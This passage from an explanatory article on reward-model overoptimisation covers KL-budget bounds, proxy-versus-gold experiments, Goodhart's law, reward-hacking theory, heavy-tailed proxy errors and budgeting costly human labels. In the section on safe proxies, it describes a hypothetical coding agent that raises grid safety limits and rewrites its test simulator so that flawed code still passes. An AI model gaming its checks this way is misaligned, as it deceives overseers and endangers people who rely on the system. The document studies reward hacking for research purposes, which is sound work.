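The limit on K comes from a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean. Because the rewards are normal, this gives

t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound tightest, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). This limit holds even when the policy is chosen with exact knowledge of every reward.

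The limit on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels provide no information about the rest, whose expected reward stays at the mean. So the policy can do no better than pick the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM compared responses suit it, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like σ√(2 log(2pM)).

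To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws up to e^K of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and picks the highest-ranked one. Since log √M is half of log M, this achieves at least about 71% of the upper limit when both budgets are large. The construction needs only the order of the responses. If the labels are noisy, it ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, which averages out most of the noise.

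The rule implies that extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.77σ to 5.16σ, so 500 times as much data allows only 37% more gain.

The proof describes a limit on true reward that flattens as the proxy is optimised, but it doesn't predict that true reward will fall. In the proof, the proxy score of each response is its expected true reward given the data. For any policy based on the same data, the average proxy score equals the average true reward, so raising one raises the other. Optimising a real reward model can lower true reward because its scores differ from these ideal estimates, especially for outputs unlike its training data.

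### Testing the rule for preference data

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a small Qwen model, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied M from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts). On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

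For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The results were similar when, instead of using best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the sampled responses to imitate training with a KL penalty.

The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, almost as much as √log M. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M (95.4% compared with 95.1%). With noiseless labels, √log M did fit better for the two larger proxies, and the differences were statistically significant.

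The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range of M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only about doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root plotted against log M is nearly a straight line. If both curves are scaled to meet at the two ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that the gain grows very slowly with data, but it doesn't establish the exact rate.

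Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p stands for how widely they apply across prompts. A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, developers could raise the budget by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples. But p is hard to measure, so the advice is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing its initial size.

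The advice also depends more on the theory than on the experiments. The fits concern the height of the peak, and Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The gold scores weren't exactly normal either, and on the four prompts they checked in detail, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. They say that tests with human preferences and actual policy training still need to be done.

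### The exact limit under a KL penalty

The covariance formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, given earlier, holds for any distribution of rewards. When the policy optimises the true reward itself, the same gain is also

gain = λ · [ KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π) ]

This follows from DPO's expression for the reward, r. Averaged over the optimised policy's outputs, r equals λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) plus a constant. Averaged over the base policy's outputs, it equals −λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π) plus the same constant. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the formula.

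Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this as disproving the rule that reward grows with √KL. But the formula also contains λ, which gets smaller as the policy moves further. For normally distributed rewards, the optimal policy shifts the average by σ²/λ, and each of the two KL terms is σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

The square-root rule is a special case of the exact formula. For normally distributed rewards, it holds at every distance from the base policy. For other reward distributions without very heavy tails, it holds approximately while the policy is close to the base policy, but can fail badly further away. For example, if a checker passes 10% of the base policy's outputs, the optimal policy approaches a 100% pass rate at 2.3 nats, and the gain in pass rate cannot exceed 0.9.

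The covariance form also extends the selection example to training. With independent normal errors, the gain at a given KL divergence is ρσ√(2 · KL), which is the perfect-proxy result multiplied by the same correlation. At 5.91 nats and ρ = 0.7, this is 2.41σ. Best-of-1,000 gains 2.27σ at the same divergence, or 94% of the most any method could achieve with this proxy.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar result in practice. They used 10,000 outputs per prompt to estimate the theoretical limit for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit at every n they tried, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO fell well short at every KL divergence tested, even though they searched widely for good training settings and reported the best runs.

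This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n. Best-of-n still isn't always the right choice for developers, because it takes many samples to produce each answer. The comparison also measured success with the same reward that the methods optimised, so it shows how efficiently they raise a score but doesn't measure overoptimisation.

### The gap between proxy and gold training

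Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare the true reward of a policy optimised for a proxy with that of a policy optimised for the gold reward at the same λ. A proxy error of e on an output multiplies that output's probability, relative to the others, by exp(e/λ). If the proxy overrates an output by 1, this factor is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

For bounded rewards, they prove an upper bound on the loss that is proportional to the proxy's root-mean-square error over the base policy's outputs, with a factor that depends on λ. They write in their conclusion that the loss depends on the mean squared error and on 1/λ, but the bound uses the square root of the mean squared error.

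A small average proxy error gives little assurance when λ is small. Suppose all outputs have the same proxy score except one, which the base policy produces once in 10,000 samples and the proxy overrates by 5. The root-mean-square error over the base policy's samples is only 0.05, but the optimised policy gives this output a probability of 1.5% at λ = 1 and 69% at λ = 0.5.

However, the loss can be zero even when the errors are large. If the errors are independent of the true reward over the base policy's outputs, the factor exp(e/λ) has the same average for good and bad outputs. It therefore cancels out of the formula for the average true reward, leaving exactly the average that optimising the gold reward would give at the same λ. The noise still increases the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. At a fixed λ, then, a proxy's harm depends on how its errors relate to the true reward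 as well as on their size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias in proxies to future work, but they prove a result about averaging several proxies, which a later section covers.

### What a gold model can't show about people

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in gold-model experiments, a small proxy that imitates a large gold model stands in for a large proxy that imitates people. The analogy works if people differ from a large reward model in much the same way as that model differs from a small one. But the gold model and its proxies are all neural networks, often from the same family, and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

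Gold models also disagree with human labels fairly often. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched human labellers' choices in 75.2% of validation pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 71.0% agreement with people for a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model and 81.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Part of the disagreement is noise in the human labels, which no model could predict. These figures come from fixed sets of outputs, so they don't show how well the models would agree with people after heavy optimisation.

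The proxy's error in predicting gold reward adds to the gold reward's error in predicting human judgement. Suppose both correlations are 0.7 and the errors are independent and normal. The proxy's correlation with human judgement is then 0.49. Best-of-1,000 sampling would raise gold reward by 2.27 standard deviations but human judgement by only 1.59. If the proxy and the gold model share a bias, the problem is worse, because exploiting the bias raises both scores and the gold curve does not fall.

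In one example from Gao and colleagues, the gold model scored a worse answer above the right one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, best-of-n chose "A sponge", the right answer, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. A single riddle is little evidence about average scores.

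The story-writing experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. Its gold model was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. Raychev et al. trained smaller Qwen models on the gold model's predictions to serve as judges, then used each judge to train policies with a version of DPO that collects new pairs from the current policy.

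Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained by the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in the gold model's ratings. One policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold model would rate the policy at its peak above the final version about 85% of the time.

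Raychev and colleagues did no human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would agree with these ratings. The gold model is a verdict-only Qwen model, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a larger Qwen model compared the best policies of each type, it preferred the ones trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is little better than chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line. A reader of several stories would notice this at once, but a judge that is given one pair at a time can easily miss it.

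Stiennon and colleagues (2020) provide some direct evidence from people. They optimised summarisation policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Labellers preferred the lightly optimised policies to the starting point, but their preference fell under heavier optimisation, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. The rise and fall is therefore not just an artefact of gold models, although this experiment was too small to test the formulas fitted later.

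A detailed curve based on human comparisons would be expensive. Measuring one policy's win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons. At the prices Lambert gives for 2026, that costs from $2,500 to $25,000 or more, so ten points on the curve for a single proxy would cost at least $25,000 and perhaps over $250,000.

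## Whether strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy must fail

In many of the experiments above, true reward rose and then fell as a policy optimised a proxy. It is tempting to conclude that this always happens if the proxy is imperfect and the optimisation is strong enough. The argument has three premises:

1. The proxy and the true reward disagree about some outputs that the policy could produce.
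2. A strong enough optimiser will find those outputs.
3. The outputs with the highest proxy scores owe those scores more to error than to true quality.

If all three premises are true, strong optimisation ends with low true reward. Proofs and experiments support each premise, but they depend on conditions that don't always hold, so failure is common but not inevitable.

The idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen:

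- *Regressional*: the winner on a noisy measure is partly lucky. With independent normal errors, as in the earlier selection example, this shrinks the gain in true reward but doesn't reverse it.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal.
- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal manipulates the measure, as when a seller buys fake reviews.

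### Almost every proxy disagrees with the true reward somewhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward but lower the average true reward. They prove that if policies can randomise freely, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

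In the earlier example of the cautious and ambitious writing styles, the proxy ranked every output to a single prompt correctly but overrated the middle one. It therefore favoured the cautious style, which always produces the middle output, over the better, ambitious style, which sometimes produces the best output and sometimes the worst.

The middle output's true reward was halfway between those of the other two, but its proxy score was 95% of the way up. Any ambitious style with a success rate between 50% and 95% would therefore have had a higher average true reward than the middle output but a lower average proxy score. The same construction works whenever the proxy and the true reward place a middle output at different points between two others. So the only useful proxy that avoids this problem is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Skalse and colleagues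 prove that this holds even among policies that already score well on the proxy.

Imperfect proxies can be safe when the choice of policies is limited. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, meaning that switching to a combination with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 to 0) but has a lower true reward (1 to 2). Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that behave differently, some imperfect but informative proxy is unhackable.

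This safety is lost if the robot may also make choices by tossing a coin. Under the two-room proxy, cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the kitchen and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic scores 0.5 on average. But the second plan has an average true reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for the first, so even this proxy is hackable.

The first premise is therefore true of practically every real proxy. But it is very little help in predicting what training will do, because it requires only that a harmful change of policy exists. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable because the robot could get a low score by solving climate change instead, which is not a practical concern. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also rejects the definition as too restrictive. A more useful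 question is which kinds of disagreement between the proxy and the true objective do harm when a policy optimises the proxy.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify one kind that always does harm in their model. They assume that:

- people care about several features of the world and always want more of each;
- the proxy rewards only some of those features;
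- all the features compete for limited resources;
- the optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go;
- trade-offs get worse as they become more extreme, so that gains in one feature can't make up for unlimited losses in another;
- at least one omitted feature can fall very far.

Under these assumptions, optimisation eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This happens because the optimiser can keep raising the proxy by moving resources from omitted features to rewarded ones until the omitted features reach their minimum.

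Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of an outcome is the sum of the four amounts. Because attention is limited, the squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and none of the four amounts can fall below zero.

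| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy increases total value, because a small loss of diversity and well-being brings a large gain in revenue and engagement. Later, the losses are large and the gains small. The proxy rises throughout, but total value ends below where it started.

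This loss is modest because no feature could go below zero. It also depends on the measured and omitted features competing for resources. If the system can't change the omitted features, raising a suitably chosen proxy also raises total value. So the result is most worrying for proxies that omit something that competes with what they measure. For example, a program's security takes work that could have gone into passing more tests, so an optimiser scored on passed tests can score higher by neglecting security.

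### Whether optimisation reaches the bad outputs

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why true reward can rise before it falls. Each policy is a point in a region with flat sides, and the proxy and the true reward each point in a direction through that region. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then slides along that side. If the two directions are less than 90° apart, the true reward rises until the optimiser hits the side. As the optimiser slides, the true reward may rise further or fall.

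Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 3 and 1 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3, and are equally likely at the start. The most direct way to raise the average proxy score moves probability from the first output to the other two, mostly to the third. By the time the first output has no probability left, the second has 40% and the third has 60%, and the average true reward has risen from 1.33 to 1.80. The only way to raise the proxy further is to move probability from the second output to the third, which lowers the average true reward until it reaches 1, when the third output has all the probability.

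Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small simulated decision problems, like finding a path across a grid. They blended the true reward with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. Even though they could optimise each proxy almost completely, the true reward fell from its peak in only 19.3% of experiments.

This is direct evidence that strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy doesn't have to reduce true reward. We can't infer much about language models from the 19.3% figure, because it depends on how the researchers generated the proxies. The absence of a drop also doesn't mean the result was good, since true reward could have risen a little and levelled off.

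They also derived a rule for stopping before any drop, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two directions. The developer tracks how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of distance it moves, and stops when this falls below sin θ times the rate along the proxy's own direction. In the example the angle is 60°, so the threshold is 87% of that rate. After the policy hits the side, its rate of gain is 33% of the original, so the developer stops there, at the peak. A developer who knew that the angle was below 19° could safely have continued.

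The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy could start to fall, and in most cases the actual true reward would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

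These simulated problems are small enough for a computer to find the best policy, but language models have far more possible outputs than any optimiser will try. If the base policy writes some exploit once in a billion samples, best-of-1,000 sampling will include it on about one prompt in a million. Policy gradient training can't reinforce the exploit until the policy writes it or something similar, though it can reach the exploit gradually if each step towards it scores a little better. The second premise is more likely to hold for long training runs and capable models than for a modest amount of sampling.

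### The information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable optimiser will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. By a catastrophe they mean a result much worse than that of an ignorant policy, which does little good but lacks the skill to do much harm.

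One of their examples is a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid. The proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent raises the limits, which reduces the count, and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid these two tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance.

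Their main theorem puts a number on this difficulty. When the designer writes the objective, nobody knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Suppose each outcome turns out to be achievable with probability p. One can then picture the outcomes as sorted at random into 1/p lists, only one of which will be available. Since the designer doesn't know which, the proxy needs a good top choice on every list. In the simplest case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, this gives

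bits of information about the true reward ≥ (1/p) · D

where D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that comes up heads as often as the designer wants a safe result and one that does so as often as a random outcome is safe.

For example, suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 9 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected contain at most 64,832 bits. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement for a real coding agent would be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

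The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a reward. The clusters are still independent of one another, and the claim that a designer would still have to specify an enormous amount depends on a further assumption about which outcomes are achievable together. A language model's pretraining text also contains much information about what people want. The theorem therefore shows how much a designer would have to specify if generalisation mostly failed, but it does not establish how well generalisation works.

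Even in this model, weaker optimisation can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information above zero, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty together beat the ignorant policy. They call this result Goldilocks' law, but it doesn't provide a way to find such a pair.

### How much of a top score is error

The third premise concerns the outputs with the highest proxy scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are independent of the true reward, whether strong optimisation fails depends on how common extremely large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

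A simple case shows the difference. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy score is above s. Integrating by parts gives

average true reward = (density of proxy scores at s) / (share of proxy scores above s)

| Distribution of the errors | Average true reward when s is large |
|---|---|
| Normal with standard deviation 1 | About s/2, so it grows without limit |
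| Exponential with mean 1 | Levels off at 1 |
| Chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³ | About 3/s, so it returns to 0 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely combines a true reward of 5 with an error of 5, because two fairly unusual values are more likely together than a single extreme one. With the heavy-tailed errors in the last row, extreme errors are much more common. The highest scores then go to ordinary outputs with huge errors, and selecting them is no better than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the results in the first and last rows.

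One might hope that a KL penalty would prevent this by keeping the policy close to the base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can't be relied on if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Take all the outputs that score above some very high level t, and raise their total probability to c/t. Each scores at least t, so together they raise the average proxy reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

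(c/t) · log [ (c/t) / P(score > t) ]

If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy writes outputs that score above t 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it writes them once in 100,000 samples, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

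Almost all of this policy's outputs are the same as before, so its average true reward hardly changes, even though a developer would see a much higher proxy reward and a tiny KL divergence.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which might still raise the true reward. They consider the bad outcome likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A proxy with a maximum score, such as a pass/fail check, rules out that outcome. But bounding the score can cause a different error if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a floor on a trading system's reward removes the extra penalty for enormous losses.

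### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that are now fairly old, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They examined total scores because nobody can observe the errors separately, and argued that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

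Sampling gives little information about outputs rarer than about one in 16,000, so the researchers also used an automated search to find text that Starling scored too highly. The best string it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would have produced it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy, about the same as best-of-n with 1.7 million samples. It would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

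These results suggest that heavy tails weren't a problem for these two models. However, a better search might find higher-scoring strings, and the results don't cover rewards from other sources, such as an agent's profit or the number of tasks it completes.

### Errors that depend on true quality

Gao and colleagues measured a clear fall in true reward under optimisation. If the proxy's errors had been light-tailed and independent of true quality, true reward would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality, although they also mention that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

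If true reward ends up below its starting level, that supports the first explanation. When errors are independent of quality, a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above a given threshold. Selection can then become useless, as in the heavy-tailed case, but it can't make the average output worse than the base policy's. The average can fall below that level only if the errors favour bad outputs.

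A proxy's error can depend on the true quality of the answer. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write ever longer ones increases the error and also makes its answers worse, because readers have to get through the padding.

Errors don't even have to favour bad outputs on average. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all others have no error. The average error is therefore zero at every level of quality. But a middling output has about a 0.2% chance of scoring above 6, while a true reward above 6 occurs only once in a billion outputs. Nearly everything above that threshold is middling, and the average true reward never gets past 1 however high the threshold goes. (Kwa and colleagues give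 the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the middling outputs need smaller errors to pass.)

### Rare errors and common errors

Whether true reward rises before it falls depends on where the proxy's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this using a model with five possible outputs and two proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
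|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A's scores are nearly correct for the common outputs but far too high for the two rare ones. Proxy B has one large error, on the most common output. The next table gives the average rewards of the best policy for each proxy as the KL penalty weakens.

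| Penalty weight λ | Proxy A | True reward under A | Proxy B | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, true reward more than doubles before it collapses. At first, optimisation mostly replaces the worthless output a with b and c, which are better. Outputs d and e become common enough to affect true reward only later. Best-of-n follows a similar path, peaking at 0.68 when n = 8. With proxy B, true reward falls from the start, so the developer's original policy is the best one.

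Proxy A would have passed the usual tests. Over the base policy's outputs, its correlation with the true reward is 0.93, and it correctly orders 94% of pairs of different outputs. These figures accurately predict the early gains, but they don't reveal the collapse because d and e make up only 4% of the sample. Proxy B has a correlation of −0.43, so a few careful human judgements of ordinary outputs would have revealed the problem. *Correlated Proxies* suggests that a case like B is arguably not reward hacking, because the measure was never a good proxy.

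Wahi also tried a more restricted optimiser, which could shift probability only in one fixed pattern and only up to a limit. With proxy A it ended at a true reward of 0.60, because it couldn't concentrate on output e. With proxy B it ended at 0.04. Limits on optimisation can protect against proxy errors on rare outputs, but they help much less when the error is on an output the policy already produces often.

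### Correlation and the effect of changing the proxy

A medical trial showed that a measure can predict an outcome well and still be a bad target. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those extra beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, the proxy, also reduce deaths. Its doctors first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then assigned the patient at random to the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that the drugs had more than doubled the death rate, even though they improved the proxy. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

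People with few extra heartbeats tended to have healthier hearts, so a doctor could have used the count to identify low-risk patients. But the drugs lowered the count without healing the heart, and they could cause fatal heart rhythms.

Light best-of-n sampling is like picking out the low-risk patients. It chooses among answers that the base policy already writes, so a correlation measured on those answers predicts its results fairly well. Training can be more like the drugs, because it can change the answers themselves. If careful answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to prefer length, and the policy may then learn to write more without taking more care. Data on how length and quality correlate in existing answers cannot show whether this will happen, so a developer has to make the model's answers longer and ask people whether they got better.

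## Dividing a budget between cheap and costly measurements

Careful human judgements can show whether a proxy still measures what people want, but a developer can afford only a limited number of them. The developer can get more from those judgements by combining them with cheap scores, both when estimating how good a finished model is and when training a better one. For estimation, a simple formula shows how much the cheap scores help. Training is harder to analyse because the proxy's errors change as the policy changes.

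### Correcting a cheap average with a few costly labels

Suppose a hospital wants to know what average score, out of 5, clinicians would give a model's summaries. A cheap language-model judge scores 10,000 summaries, and its average is 4.1. Clinicians score another 100, chosen at random from the same source, and their average is 3.8. The judge's average on those 100 is 4.2, so the judge seems to overrate summaries by about 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from 4.1 gives a corrected estimate of 3.7.

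Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend this idea from averages to many other statistics. For averages, they note, survey statisticians have long used the same correction. With N cheap scores and n costly labels, where the clinicians' score plays the part of the true reward r\*, the estimate is

(average of r̂ over the N outputs) − (average of r̂ − r\* over the n outputs)

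A biased judge inflates both averages equally, so the bias cancels and the estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. The method also gives a valid confidence interval. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently found that these intervals contained the true value as often as they should. An earlier method for the same problem gave valid intervals only under very strong assumptions.

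The two sets of outputs must come from the same distribution, so labels on the base policy's summaries can't correct the judge's scores for a policy trained later. The basic method also requires a judge that wasn't trained on the n costly labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers the case where those labels are the only training data for the judge, and it gives more precise results than setting some of them aside for training.

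### How much the cheap scores are worth

Being right on average doesn't make an estimate precise. If the judge's errors vary widely, the correction adds more noise than the cheap scores remove. In Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, the solution is to give the cheap scores a weight w:

(average of r\* over n) + w · [ (average of r̂ over N) − (average of r̂ over n) ]

Setting w = 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and setting w = 1 gives the original method. The term in square brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed w.

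If cheap scores are abundant, the average over N is practically exact, and all the remaining variance comes from the n labelled outputs. With σ and σ̂ as the standard deviations of r\* and r̂, and ρ as their correlation, the variance of the estimate is

(σ² − 2wρσσ̂ + w²σ̂²) / n

This is smallest when w = ρσ/σ̂, which gives

σ² · (1 − ρ²) / n

Without the judge, the variance would be σ²/n. The cheap scores therefore have the same effect as multiplying the number of costly labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). That factor is 1.3 for ρ = 0.5, about 2 for ρ = 0.7, and 5.3 for ρ = 0.9.

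The original method sets w = 1. With equal standard deviations, its variance is 2(1 − ρ)σ²/n, so it does worse than using the costly labels alone if ρ is below 0.5. PPI++ estimates the best weight from the data, and in large samples it is essentially never worse than ignoring the judge.

A mediocre proxy helps less with estimation than with selection. In the earlier example with normal errors, best-of-n selection using a proxy with ρ = 0.5 achieved half the gain it would with a perfect proxy. The same correlation reduces the number of costly labels needed for an estimate by only a quarter.

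### A worked budget

Suppose the hospital has $2,000 to spend. A judge's score costs 5 cents, as it did for Croxford and colleagues, and a clinician's score costs $20, which assumes $120 an hour for ten minutes' work. The judge scores M summaries, and clinicians also score n of them. With the best weight, the variance is

σ² · [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M ]

If a costly score costs C and a cheap one c, minimising this for a fixed budget gives

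M/n = ρ/√(1 − ρ²) · √(C/c)

Here C/c is 400, so its square root is 20. The table gives the best plans, rounded so that each costs exactly $2,000. Without the judge, the money would buy 100 clinician scores.

| Correlation ρ | Clinician scores | Judge scores | Worth as many clinician scores as | If judge scores were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 800 | 106 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 1,200 | 126 | 133 |
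| 0.7 | 95 | 2,000 | 178 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 3,600 | 432 | 526 |

Even with a very good judge, over 90% of the money goes to clinicians. After a few thousand cheap scores, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how wrong the judge is, and more cheap scores don't reduce it.

The hospital won't know ρ in advance, but a rough guess is enough. If it uses the plan for ρ = 0.9 and the correlation turns out to be 0.7, its budget is worth 174 clinician scores, compared with 178 under the best plan for 0.7.

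The price ratio matters more when the two prices are closer. At ρ = 0.7, a cheap score is worth buying only if it costs less than about a sixth as much as a costly one. The GPT-5.2 Pro labels mentioned earlier cost about $0.36 each, nearly as much as the crowdworkers' labels, so for estimation it would usually be better to spend the whole budget on crowdworkers.

### When the judge is no better than the model

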